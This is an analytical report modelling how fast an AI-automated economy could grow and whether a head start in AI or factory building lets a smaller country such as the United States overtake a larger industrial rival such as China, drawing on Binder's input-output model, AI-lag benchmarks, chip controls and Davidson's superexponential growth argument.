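Suppose the planner wants more power stations. Building them takes turbines, transformers, steel and concrete, and the industries that make these have little to spare. The planner therefore expands the machinery and metal industries first and builds the power stations later.

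Over a long enough period, the best industries to build first hardly depend on whether the planner finally wants electricity, tanks or shoes. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, after the American word for a toll motorway. On a long journey, a driver does best to take the motorway, even if it lies off the direct route, and leave it only near the end. The motorway here is the fastest-growing mix of industries. A planner who wants as many shoes as possible in twenty years should therefore build machine tools first and shoe factories last.

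The theorem doesn't help a planner who has little time. A government that expects a war in eighteen months would do better to convert its existing factories to arms production than to expand its machine-tool industry. That favours whichever country already has more factories.

### How long the first doubling takes

Industries grow at very different speeds during the shift, so the economy has no single doubling date. Binder measures growth by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because making anything takes energy. Utilities are also the slowest to expand of the industries that matter for growth. The table gives the years from full automation until utilities output reaches each multiple of today's level.

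| Assumptions | Twice | Four times | Eight times | Maximum growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 0.57 |
| Robots and computing at their estimated cost, present hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 0.53 |
| The same costs, emergency hours | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 0.71 |

At emergency hours, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. A growth rate of 0.71 a year implies a doubling time of about one year, so by the third doubling the economy has nearly finished shifting to that rate.

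Output of machinery and primary metals doubles within months because the United States makes so little of them that diverting a small amount of resources is enough. Electricity takes longer because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the present grid uses about $7.60 of equipment and structures for each dollar of yearly output. Power stations also have little room to increase their hours, since they already run for the equivalent of about 140 of the 168 hours in a week, compared with about 40 for construction sites and 46 for mines.

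An economy that began with the fastest-growing mix and grew at 0.71 a year would reach eight times its starting size in 2.9 years. The United States starts with the wrong mix and takes 4.9 years on the emergency path, so shifting the mix delays it by two years. With free labour and present hours, the delay is about three and a half years.

Robot supply doesn't limit the economy's growth in this model. The number of robots passes 20 million after about four years at emergency hours and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth year. Binder compares the early part of this increase with Epoch AI's supply-chain estimate for humanoids in 2030 and finds that the two roughly agree, allowing some time for the first robot factories to open.

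### Construction delays and saving

The milestones above assume that a power station starts working as soon as the planner commits the materials for it. When Binder adds a delay before the plant starts, the first doubling slows the most. His model begins with nothing under construction, so with a six-month delay, no new capacity arrives until month six. This slightly overstates the slowdown, since real economies always have some plants half built.

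Binder considers six months realistic for buildings and about five weeks for equipment. Together these lengthen the first doubling at emergency hours from 2.4 years to about four. In his August summary, he therefore says that electricity would double in about four years and again in another two.

Saving also matters. In another version of the model, the planner can invest at most a fixed share of output, and consumption in each industry can't fall below today's level. Each cell gives the years until utilities output reaches twice and then four times today's level, at emergency hours.

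| Most that the planner may invest | No delay | Six-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above about 70% | 2.4, 3.8 | 4.1, 6.0 | 5.6, 7.8 |
| 50% | 2.6, 4.5 | 4.3, 6.6 | 5.8, 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8, 6.6 | 5.3, 8.5 | 6.7, over 10 |

Investing more than about 70 percent of output doesn't speed up growth, because the machinery and construction industries can't absorb the extra resources any faster. This weakens the argument that an authoritarian government could win by holding consumption down, at least for the first few years. With no delay, a rival that invests at most half its output reaches the first doubling only about two months later and the second about eight months later. A country that invests no more than 30 percent falls 17 months behind at the first doubling and nearly three years behind at the second.

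Consumption also can't rise immediately. Several industries now send all their spare output to consumers, so they would have to build capacity before they could serve both consumers and investors. If consumption began to grow quickly after one year, the first doubling would take about 3.2 years instead of 2.4.

### Why scrapping houses and offices barely helps

The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets. Much of this is housing, shops, offices and hospitals, and a fast-growing industrial economy would build far fewer of them. The planner might be able to demolish some of these buildings and reuse the parts.

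Binder tested this by allowing the planner to demolish anything and recover a given fraction of its value as construction, machinery or electronics. Even when that fraction was unrealistically high, electricity reached its milestones at most a few months sooner. Most buildings are in use, so demolishing them would lower living standards, and a house is of little use for building a factory. Postponing purchases of durable goods such as cars and refrigerators helps even less, because they make up less than 2 percent of consumption.

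The crews and cement plants used to build houses are more useful for industrial growth than the houses, because they could help build factories instead. So when one country's industry looks larger than another's, it matters whether that country has more buildings or more capacity to build.

### A two-year head start on the slow path

The transition model describes only one country. To see what it does to a head start, suppose that Large and Small both follow the emergency path with no construction delays, that Large's industry is three times the size of Small's, and that Small starts two years earlier. If an economy has grown by a factor of S(t) after t years of automation, then t years after Small's start

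Small = 100 × S(t) and Large = 300 × S(t − 2).

In Binder's milestones, S reaches 2, 4 and 8 after 2.4, 3.8 and 4.9 years. The comparison here is this report's own calculation from those milestones and does not appear in his work. It assumes steady growth between milestones, growth at 0.71 a year after the last one, and no growth in Large before it starts.

Small needs 1.6 doublings to reach 300, which would take 19 months if it doubled every year from the start but takes 3.2 years on this path. When Large starts, Small has at most 178, compared with the 400 it would have had with yearly doubling. Large then goes through its own slow years while Small speeds up, and Small passes Large 4.6 years after Small started, when both have about 660.

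Small still comes out ahead in the long run. Both countries lose the same two years to the shift, so the losses cancel, and Small ends up with e^(0.71 × 2)/3, or about 1.4, times Large's industry, close to the ratio of four to three from the simpler calculation. The slow first doubling delays the benefit of a head start but does not reduce it.

The table repeats the calculation for other head starts.

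| Small's head start | Small's size when Large (300) starts | Years from Small's start until it passes Large | Small's eventual size relative to Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 133 | Never | 0.7 |
| 2 years | 178 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 years | 269 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 4 years | 454 | 3.2 | 5.7 |

The date when Small overtakes Large is sensitive to the assumptions if the head start is only slightly longer than the break-even, which is just under 19 months here. If Large's ordinary industry grew by 2.5 percent a year while it waited, Small would pass it after 4.9 years instead of 4.6.

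Construction delays do more damage, because they also lower the growth rate that both economies eventually reach. With b at 0.71 and a delay of half a year, the formula g = b × e^(−gL) from the discussion of doubling times gives growth of 0.54 per year. At that rate, a threefold lead in size equals two years of growth, so a two-year head start ends in a tie. If both countries also reinvested only half their output and doubled every 20 months, Small would never exceed 77 percent of Large's size. A two-year head start beats a threefold lead only if the eventual doubling time is shorter than about 15 months.

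These dates are for electricity, and Small would overtake Large at other times in other industries. Machinery doubles within months, so Small's output of machines would pass Large's present output long before its output of power did. Small might therefore have the larger machine-tool industry for a year or two while Large still had the larger economy. If drones decided a war, Small could be ahead sooner than the table suggests. But machine tools can't make more machine tools while they are making drone parts, so diverting them to arms early would slow the shift that was supposed to put Small ahead.

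### What a better starting mix is worth

So far both countries have started with the American mix of industries. A country that already makes a lot of machinery, metal and power should get through the shift sooner.

The two-good economy from the discussion of doubling times shows why the first doubling is slow. Making one machine a year takes one machine and two buildings, making one building a year takes one machine, and nothing wears out. Suppose two countries each have four goods in total. One has three machines and one building, and the other has one machine and three buildings.

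The country with three machines has room to make only half a machine a year. That takes half of one machine's time, so the other two and a half machines put up two and a half buildings a year, which soon ends the shortage of space. The country with one machine can fill only two of its three buildings. It does best to use its machine to make more machines, and after five months it has enough to fill the third building. Both countries then settle towards equal numbers of machines and buildings, growing at 50 percent a year. After five years the first country has 57 machines and buildings in total, and the second has 40. The ratio then stays the same, which at that growth rate keeps the first country about nine months ahead.

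A similar correction applies to Large and Small. Let C be a country's eventual size relative to a country of the same starting size that was in the fastest-growing mix from the beginning. On the emergency path, with size measured by electricity, C for the United States is about 0.25, because losing two years at 0.71 a year leaves an economy a quarter as large as it would have been. With a head start D and a size ratio R, the eventual ratio of Small to Large is

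(e^(gD) / R) × (C for Small / C for Large).

The two values of C cancel if they are equal, as they were in the example. If Large's C were 0.34 instead of 0.25, its threefold lead would exactly offset the two-year head start. Large would need to shorten its own shift by only five or six months, and that shift takes the United States two years at emergency hours.

This calculation assumes a threefold lead. With China's present 1.6-to-one lead in manufacturing value added, Large would have to complete the shift about 16 months faster than Small to stay level, which is much harder.

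China probably starts with a better mix of industries than the United States. In 2016 the St. Louis Fed listed it as the world's largest producer of machine tools and the source of about 60 percent of the world's cement and half its coal, besides its enormous steel output. These figures are old, and they measure production rather than each industry's share of the Chinese economy. Still, an economy needs cement, steel and machine tools to add factories, and machinery makes up only about 1 percent of American output.

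The estimate can't be much firmer for now. Without Chinese data, Binder could only guess that China's maximum growth rate was somewhat higher, and that guess doesn't cover how far China would have to shift to reach it. For a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, from May 2026, he looked for tables from developing countries but found none detailed enough to use. In his historical American tables, the maximum rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947, as firms replaced workers with machinery. This fits his guess about China but doesn't confirm it.

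Giving steel and cement too much weight would also be misleading. In the two-good economy, the third building was useless until there were machines to put in it, and surplus steel would be useless too if the country couldn't make enough bearings, control systems or chips. A country's lead in steel or machine tools also partly reflects its better mix of industries, so using that lead as the size ratio and then adding an allowance for the mix would count part of the advantage twice.

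### Weak points of the transition model

Binder's model assumes a planner who sees the whole economy and never makes a mistake. Real investors would order too many of some machines and too few of others, wait for permits, and argue over who owned the designs. The modeled shift is therefore close to the fastest possible under the model's assumptions, and a real country would take longer. If Small went first, it would suffer more from these delays than Large, which could see which parts had run short in Small and order them early.

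The emergency path also assumes that every plant runs around the clock from the first day, when there are hardly any robots to staff the extra shifts. People would have to fill them, perhaps office workers who had lost their jobs to AI. The first doubling takes 4.3 years at present hours and 2.4 at emergency hours, a difference nearly as large as the head start in the example. If Small kept to present hours and Large went straight to emergency hours, Small would first double 4.3 years after it started, and Large 0.1 years later. Large would then still be three times as big as Small.

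Some of the model's errors make it underestimate growth. It doesn't let a country import more machines than it does now. Buying machine tools abroad would be the obvious way for Small to fix its bad mix, if someone would sell them. The model also keeps the production methods of 2017. With better methods, Binder's maximum growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year. Even at the low end of that range, a two-year head start would eventually leave Small two and a half times the size of Large. But Small would still have to build its first machines with the factories it has now.

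A table with only 71 industries can mask shortages of particular goods by grouping them into larger categories. Chips share a line with all other computer and electronic products, so this table is even less able to reveal a chip shortage than the full one. Replying to readers as djbinder, Binder added that his calculations assume that the research needed for AI and robot workers is already done and that computing costs are comparable to those of a human brain. He wrote that growth could slow sharply if AI needed a thousand times as much computing, though he doubted that this would last as the cost of running AI fell.

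In the model, full automation also happens on one day. Much of the shift towards machinery and power could take place earlier, in the stage Forethought describes when AI directs human workers. Binder similarly says that an economy close to AGI will probably have already moved some way towards automation and capital goods, which would shorten the shift. But he adds that it could be lengthened by a delay before investors redirect their money, and by slow construction while robots are still learning the work.

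A government could also deliberately begin the shift before AGI, since human workers can already build power stations and machine-tool plants. If Small spent the years before automation building these and Large did not, Small's industry would speed up sooner once the machines took over. The same preparation by Large could cancel a head start that Small had in AI. A country's head start therefore depends on what it built beforehand as well as on when its AI became good enough.

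## How long one country could start before another

Most estimates put the best Chinese AI three to nine months behind the best American AI. The gap between when the two countries start automated production could be much longer, or China could start first, because a country also needs computing power, permission to build automated factories, and time to get them running.

These delays add up only when one step has to wait for another. Suppose American AI becomes good enough to run factories today and Chinese AI does so six months later. Suppose also that a new factory takes 24 months to build in the United States and nine in China. If neither country builds until it has the AI, Chinese production starts in month 15, nine months before American production. If only the United States had built its factories while waiting for the AI, it would start today, 15 months before China.

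### The lag in AI

Researchers usually measure China's lag by finding the older American model that a new Chinese model matches and counting the months between the two releases. Much of the evidence concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The best American models are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer.

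Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, on an index that combines many tests. Its page *Open-weight models* puts the gap at about three months in October 2025. The lag is longer on some skills. In October 2026 the best open model was six to seven months behind at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

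*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on short exercises, but in a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. Running a factory is more like the long exercise, so the larger gap is probably more relevant to automated production.

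The American government's testing centre, CAISI, found a longer lag. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, although DeepSeek's own published results implied about two. On a public programming test, DeepSeek's model scored 74 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, they scored 44 and 78. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so public tests may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that they understate it by almost a factor of two. But people who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside providers, which may run the models badly and so exaggerate the gap.

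Other figures fall in the same range. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December. DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Froman's *China, the United States, and the AI Race* quotes the same range from David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar at the time. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months.

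None of these figures directly measures how much earlier one country could start an industrial explosion than another. They compare release dates, but a company can use a model for months before releasing it. They also measure how long the follower took to reach a level that the leader had already passed, while the industrial explosion depends on a level that nobody has reached. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two American models made in April 2026.

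The tests also have little to do with factories. AISI says its findings allow no inference about anything except cyber skills. One Epoch AI test is closer to physical work and measures how well models reason about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, with open models about seven months behind. To assemble the furniture, a robot would also need physical skills that the test doesn't measure.

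The figures for open models may be more useful for estimating other countries' lag than China's. A country with no AI companies of its own can download the best open model, so its lag in AI could also be four to seven months. When it could start automated production would then depend on its chips and factories.

### What a gap is worth

The table shows the doubling time T at which a head start of D cancels a lead of R to one, using the parity formula T = D/log2(R). It covers a threefold lead and China's present 1.6-to-one lead in manufacturing value added. The last column shows how much the early starter grows during its head start if its industry doubles every year.

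| Head start | Break-even doubling time, threefold lead | Break-even doubling time, 1.6-to-one lead | Growth at yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5 months | 5.9 months | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 3.8 months | 8.8 months | 1.4-fold |
| 1 year | 7.6 months | 18 months | 2-fold |
| 2 years | 15 months | 2.9 years | 4-fold |
| 5 years | 3.2 years | 7.4 years | 32-fold |

If industry doubles every year, a lead of four to seven months multiplies the early starter's industry by only 1.3 to 1.5. A country that began at a third of its rival's size would still be at most half as large as its rival. Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that a six-month lead would put the winner in a categorically different position, and he is right unless industry doubles several times a year.

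A one-year gap would cancel a threefold lead only if industry doubled in less than eight months, which is faster than Binder's estimates for today's production methods but within his range for better ones. A two-year gap would cancel it if industry doubled every 15 months, which is very close to his estimate for plants running at emergency hours with construction delays. If people also consumed a large part of the output, industry would double too slowly for that. A five-year gap would be enough at all of these speeds, and even if industry doubled only every three years, as robot production now does on average.

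The important question is therefore whether a few months' lead in AI could become a lead of two years or more in production.

### Computing power

The United States is trying to keep China behind for longer by limiting its access to advanced chips. Chinese companies have got around earlier controls by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centers. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), a US Commerce Department rule has restricted such rentals since November 19. Some operators that already serve Chinese customers need permission by February 17, 2027, to continue.

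Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had planned to release its next flagship in November 2026 but may now release it in 2027, according to unnamed people familiar with the companies cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, normally releases a major model every six months and still has some access to foreign computing power. The article's sources say Moonshot expects to need a year or longer if it loses all of that access, because China could not supply enough computing power to replace it.

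If Moonshot took a year to produce each new model, and each still brought the progress that American companies make in six months, Moonshot would fall another six months behind every year. A six-month lag would grow to 18 months after two years. This projection is probably too pessimistic, since a longer wait between models usually brings a larger improvement. A shortage of computing power can also push developers to use it more efficiently. Z.ai says its newest model matches others about three times its size.

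An 18-month lag would cancel a threefold industrial lead only if industry doubled about every 11 months. It would cancel a 1.6-to-one lead if industry doubled every two years or slightly longer, which is much more plausible. So whether the curbs work for long enough to matter depends partly on how large China's advantage is.

Chinese companies could also switch to Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that the rule would affect developers differently, because Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centers while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. He called 2027 a critical year for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. When running a model, Nvidia's Rubin chip can do roughly 25 times as many calculations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT, according to figures from Tom's Hardware. China could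 make up the difference by building more chips, but building 25 times as many would be hard for an industry that still imports critical equipment.

Running the first factories would take far fewer chips. At Binder's speculative figure of 130 workers per eight-chip server, about 62,000 chips could do the mental work of a million workers. If that is anywhere near right, the chip controls would delay China's start mainly by delaying the AI. A chip shortage could slow China again later, when it needed chips for tens of millions of robots.

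### The first factories

Once a country has the AI, it needs somewhere to make the robots. Epoch AI estimates that a new factory would take six to nine months to build in China in the best case, assuming unlimited money, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began.

The United States could save time by converting car plants, which have the floor space, power supply and assembly lines that a robot factory needs. Epoch AI thinks a full conversion would take six to ten months. Ford changed a plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Converted car factories also helped American tank production grow 4.5-fold a year after the Second World War mobilisation, up from 2.6-fold a year before it.

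In the earlier example, the United States needed 24 months to build new factories and started nine months after China. With converted plants, it would start in six to ten months. China would wait six months for the AI and another six to nine for its factories, so it would start in month 12 to 15. The United States would then start two to nine months before China. If production doubled every year, that head start would be worth a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Converting plants would move the American start forward by more than a six-month lead in AI would.

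Converting existing plants would give the United States only limited robot production. Epoch AI estimates that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or about 37 plants the size of Ford's in Louisville, which has about 3 million. New factories could add the space, but they take longer to build in the United States. Epoch AI assumes that people do the work at first, and estimates that this would require 40,000 construction workers and between 40,000 and 120,000 people to operate the plants, which are small numbers for a large country.

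Robot assembly is also only one step, so a country with robot factories but no gearboxes for the robots' joints would not have started. Epoch AI notes that being in the same industrial clusters as their customers helps Chinese gearbox suppliers improve their products much faster than their Japanese competitors, whose customers are farther away.

Some weapons need much less preparation. Ukraine's makers of small remotely piloted drones started in artisan workshops rather than conventional factories, and raised output to over 2 million a year. A country could therefore arm itself with some kinds of drone before its industry began to compound.

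### Permission to build

Governments could also delay their own industries. Binder's argument that a ban would only push the factories next door works best within a single country. A factory that moves from California to Nevada is still American, so a state ban hardly affects when the country starts. If the whole country bans automated factories and they move abroad, its start is delayed for as long as the ban lasts. So if Binder is right, an industrial explosion would be hard to prevent, but a country that tried would lose ground to others.

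The computing rule is a partial test of whether activity moves when one government blocks it, and the blocked activity seems to have moved only partly and with some loss of time. The Business Times reports that Moonshot has been trying to rent more computing power in Europe, as Binder would expect. But Moonshot still expects long delays if it is cut off completely, and Tom's Hardware reports that the rule has left excess computing capacity in Asia.

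This is a hard case for Binder's argument because American companies design chips that other countries want, so the American government can restrict their use abroad. A government that only banned robots at home would have no such power over its neighbors. His argument should therefore hold better for a ban on factories than for controls on chips, at least until a country cuts off a part that its neighbors' factories can't run without.

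Binder also expects AI workers to spread through the economy more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains, and he notes that people adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. This expectation is reasonable for software, but robots have to be made in factories and usually need buildings to work in, so permits for land, construction and power could still delay them by a year or two.

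A delay would also set a country back more than it first appeared to. In Binder's model of the shift to automated production, at emergency hours and without construction delays, an economy's electricity output rises by about a third in the first year and by 78 percent in the first two. A rival that waited two years would see its competitor less than twice as far ahead as before, but the gap would be fourfold once both economies had finished the shift. Machinery output would give an earlier warning because it doubles within months. A government that judged the race by GDP or electricity could wait too long before lifting a ban.

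### If the larger country starts first

Most examples so far have given the smaller country the head start, because the United States leads in AI. If China started first, its head start would multiply its size advantage, and the eventual ratio would be R × 2^(D/T). With a threefold size advantage and yearly doubling, a nine-month head start would eventually make Large five times the size of Small, and a two-year head start would make it twelve times the size.

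Large's initial lead and its head start add up when both are measured in time. A threefold lead is worth 19 months at yearly doubling, so a nine-month head start would put Small 28 months behind, and a two-year head start 43 months behind. Small could then catch up only by growing faster for a long time. If Small grew at 0.8 a year and Large at 0.4, the twelvefold lead produced by a two-year head start would last more than six years, compared with 2.75 years for a threefold lead.

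China could start first without having the best AI because it builds factories faster and already uses far more robots. Froman reports that China has roughly 2 million industrial robots and installed about 295,000 in 2024, while American factories installed 34,000. Nearly half of the new manufacturing equipment sold in China in a year included features such as machine vision or autonomous control. The government wants AI in every key sector by 2035. Today's robots can't do most factory jobs, but the engineers who install them learn how to fit machines into production lines.

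The evidence on adoption does not all favor China. Minval Politika's *Скрытое преимущество США в сфере ИИ*, a Russian summary of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, argues that American companies' heavier use of cloud software puts the United States ahead in adopting AI. China could still be ahead in factories, because using robots well there requires different things from using AI well in an office. Factory automation is also closer to what would start an industrial explosion.

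A Chinese head start would matter much less if industry grew slowly. If industry doubled every five years, starting nine months early would raise a threefold lead only to 3.3-fold.

### Early and late starters in history

Earlier industrial revolutions show how large a gap a long delay can open. In 1800 income per head in Britain was about five times as high as in Mali. It is now about 25 times as high, so the gap has grown fivefold, or by 2.3 doublings. A delay of 116 years would open a fivefold gap if income per head doubled every 50 years, but 28 months would be enough if it doubled every year. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* raises the possibility of AI causing a second split between countries like the one that followed the Industrial Revolution.

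Mali's case shows what happens to a country that adopts new methods late and incompletely, although the comparison with Britain is of income per head rather than industrial stock, and the two were never competing for industrial leadership. The economists Comin and Mestieri studied the spread of 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries. They found that new technologies reach poor countries sooner than they used to, but that the gap in how much countries use them has widened. The arrival of a country's first imported robot would likewise be a poor guide to when its automated production would begin to compound.

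Some countries that started late have caught up, as China did more than a century after Britain and the United States had industrialised. A country growing at 12 percent a year, the average for Chinese manufacturing during its boom, takes about 18 years to close a fivefold gap with a rival growing at 2.5 percent.

This kind of catching up depended on the leader growing slowly. In an industrial explosion, the early starter would be growing about as fast as its machines allowed, and a follower that copied everything would only match its growth rate. Cheap labor would not help the follower attract factories either. To catch up, it would have to wait for the leader to slow down, perhaps because the leader had used up its cheap oil or its people wanted to consume more.

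The first country to invent a technology has also not reliably been the one that gained most from it. Jeffrey Ding argues in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022) that the countries that rose were those that spread a new technology through many industries. Britain developed a cheap way of making wrought iron in the late 1700s, but it had little effect on economic growth until about 1815, when iron machinery had become common.

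Ding's main example is the United States between 1870 and 1914. Britain, France and Germany were more advanced in science and made sophisticated machine tools, but American companies used machine tools in far more industries, to make products from standard, interchangeable parts. Ding credits this largely to training. Britain produced too few mechanical engineers, and Germany's were too cut off from industry. In the United States, a law that created public universities in every state helped raise the number of universities from fewer than 20 to more than a hundred within a few decades.

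Ding thinks AI might take four decades to affect national productivity if it follows the pattern of earlier technologies. With a lag that long, a few months' lead in AI would matter little, and the country that was better at using AI would have plenty of time to overtake. But the delay in his examples came largely from the time needed to train enough people to apply the technology. An AI that could do engineers' work could greatly shorten that delay, both for the inventor and for any rival able to run a similar AI. The rival would still have to build its factories and power stations, which could take months or years.

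## Whether the larger economy grows faster, and whether growth stays inside a border

The comparisons of Large and Small have mostly used growth rates that don't depend on size. If a bigger economy grew faster, Large's lead would widen without further effort or better AI.

Growth is superexponential when the growth rate itself rises as the economy gets larger or more advanced. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects this after full automation, because a country could then use its output to add labour as well as machines. If a country doubled its robots, machines and materials but kept its methods the same, its output would double, and growth would be only exponential. But factories would also make computers to run AI systems that do research. The better methods they found would let the same robots produce more, so the next doubling would come sooner.

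With AI researchers, a country could double its research effort whenever it doubled its output. Research doesn't accelerate growth this way today, because a richer country can't manufacture scientists and new ideas get harder to find.

### An equation in which size sets the pace

Davidson illustrates the argument with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t).

Here Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is time, and k is a constant that has the same value for every country. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, where Y is output at that moment, so it doubles whenever output doubles, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months and the third three months. All the later doublings fit within two years of the start, and the curve goes vertical at the two-year mark, when t = 1/(kY0).

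Suppose Large starts with 300 and Small with 100 on the same day. Large's curve goes vertical when 300kt reaches 1. At that moment 100kt is one-third, so Small has 100/(1 − 1/3), or 150, which is only 1.5 times what it started with.

To stay level, Small must reach 300 before Large starts. Its first doubling takes 1/(200k), and it reaches 300 after 2/(300k), which is 1.33 times as long. With T for Small's first doubling time and R for the size ratio, the head start it needs is

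D = 2T × (1 − 1/R).

With a constant doubling time, Small would need 1.585 doubling times.

No real economy would reach the vertical point, which is an artefact of the equation, because that would require infinite energy, and factories that take months to build can't double in a day. Davidson's argument requires only that output eventually doubles every couple of years. In his example, one country's GDP is 50 percent larger than another's. At 3 percent growth, the leader is about 14 years ahead, and it stays 14 years ahead if both follow the same path. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the other's.

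The gap would be much smaller if AI arrived in both countries on the same date, since the 14-year delay would then shrink to months.

### How much the lead would widen

In Davidson's equation the growth rate doubles each time output does. Forethought's estimates of how fast robots get cheaper with experience, described earlier, suggest that doubling the growth rate could take from one to five doublings of output, with three for the economy as a whole. The table extends the equation to slower rates of learning. Each country learns only from its own production, and Small's first doubling takes a year. The third column stops after nine doublings of Large's industry, about as far as the world's industry could grow under the earlier estimate of available sunlight.

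| Doublings of output before the growth rate doubles | Small's growth when Large's curve goes vertical | Large relative to Small after Large has grown 512-fold | Head start that keeps Small level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Davidson's equation) | 1.5-fold | About 1,000 to 1 | 16 months |
| 3 | 35-fold | 93 to 1 | 18 months |
| 5 | 3,300-fold | 22 to 1 | 18 months |
| The rate never rises | No vertical point | 3 to 1 | 19 months |

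Small needs almost the same head start as it would with a constant growth rate, but it ends up much further behind if it falls short. In the three-doubling case, if Small starts one year early, it has 200 when Large starts with 300, and by the time Large has grown 512-fold, Large is ten times Small's size. If Small starts two years early, it has 493 when Large starts with 300, and by the time Small has grown another 512-fold, Small is almost 15 times Large's size. With a constant growth rate, Large would stay ahead by three to two in the first case, and Small would stay ahead by four to three in the second.

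These head starts also depend on which economy's first doubling takes a year. Binder's estimate of about a year comes from American data, so it describes Small. If Large's first doubling took about a year instead, Small's would take about 17 months in the three-doubling case, and Small would need a head start of 26 months, or four years in Davidson's equation.

Modern history offers little evidence that size alone makes a country grow faster. Switzerland has a small fraction of the United States' population but is as rich per head, because Swiss firms use methods and machines developed all over the world. If countries kept learning from each other this way, Large and Small would speed up together and the ratio would stay at three. The widening in the table therefore depends on knowledge staying inside the country that produced it.

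### Trade and the size of the bloc

The first objection Davidson considers to his argument is that countries trade. If two countries trade extensively, their growth depends on the size of their combined economy. The United States has about a quarter of the world's GDP. If it tried to outgrow everyone else by itself, the other countries could form a trading bloc with three-quarters of GDP and outgrow it instead. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest because of its size.

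Davidson doubts that the United States could get more than half of world output by negotiating trade separately with each country. Its threat to stop trading would be weak, since the bloc would outgrow the United States, and a deal that kept everyone's share constant would seem natural and fair. Trade hasn't given the United States a majority of world output in the past century.

He thinks a lead in AI might let one country greatly increase its share of world GDP. Britain's share rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If the United States similarly grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world, its share would exceed 70 percent. China, starting from about a fifth of world GDP, would reach two-thirds with the same gain.

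Britain took four centuries to make its eightfold gain, or three doublings that no other country matched. At one doubling a year, a country would need a three-year head start to do the same. Reaching half of world output would take less. The United States has a quarter of world GDP, so it would have to triple relative to everyone else, which would take 19 months. In manufacturing, where its share is only 17 percent, it would need 27 months, while China, with 28 percent, would need 16. The gap between American and Chinese AI is only a few months, which is too short for either country to reach half.

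An alliance could hold more than half of world GDP without any head start. Davidson counts the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, whose shares add up to about 50.5 percent. A majority that small would take a very long time to matter. In the three-doubling case, a bloc that began with 50.5 percent would be only 1.17 times the size of its rival after growing 512-fold. Davidson's faster equation would make it 11 times as large. A bloc that began with 60 percent would be ten times its rival's size even in the three-doubling case. The alliance's GDP also includes a great many services, and China's share of manufacturing is larger than its share of GDP.

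Trade also makes it hard to keep growing faster than one's partners. Suppose trade between Large and Small adds 30 a year to their combined output, split evenly. Each receives 15, which is 15 percent of Small's output but only 5 percent of Large's. Small grows faster, but this advantage disappears as it catches up. The fast-growing East Asian economies of the late twentieth century similarly slowed once their income per head approached that of other rich countries.

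This makes trade useful to a small country that wants to catch up and much less useful to one that wants to pull far ahead of everyone else. A country that gave up trade could avoid sharing the gains, but it would have to make everything itself. The argument is weaker for an automated economy, because most of its growth could come from its own machines making more machines. It also assumes that the gains from trade are split evenly, but a country that sold something no one else could make might keep most of them for years.

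### Doing without foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips in particular go through many essential steps in different countries. Davidson imagines that the United States already produces more than half of world output and suddenly stops trading. If every country's output then fell to a third of its previous level, the United States would still have more than half of the total and could outgrow the others from there. It might not need to stop trading, because it could use its strong position to negotiate a deal that let it pull ahead without those losses. He thinks a gradual separation is especially plausible, with American output growing more slowly for a time but never falling.

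How long an economy takes to recover from a sudden break depends on its doubling time. An economy that has fallen to a third of its size needs 1.6 doublings to recover, which takes 11 days if output doubles weekly and 19 months if it doubles yearly. Davidson's comparison of the loss to "a few weeks of slower growth" fits only the faster case. In the slower case, a government that had just spent years getting ahead might not want to spend 19 months recovering.

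His example also assumes that everyone loses equally. If the leader had 60 percent of world output and the rest had 40, and output fell to a third of its previous level in the leading country but only to half elsewhere, the two sides would then have equal output.

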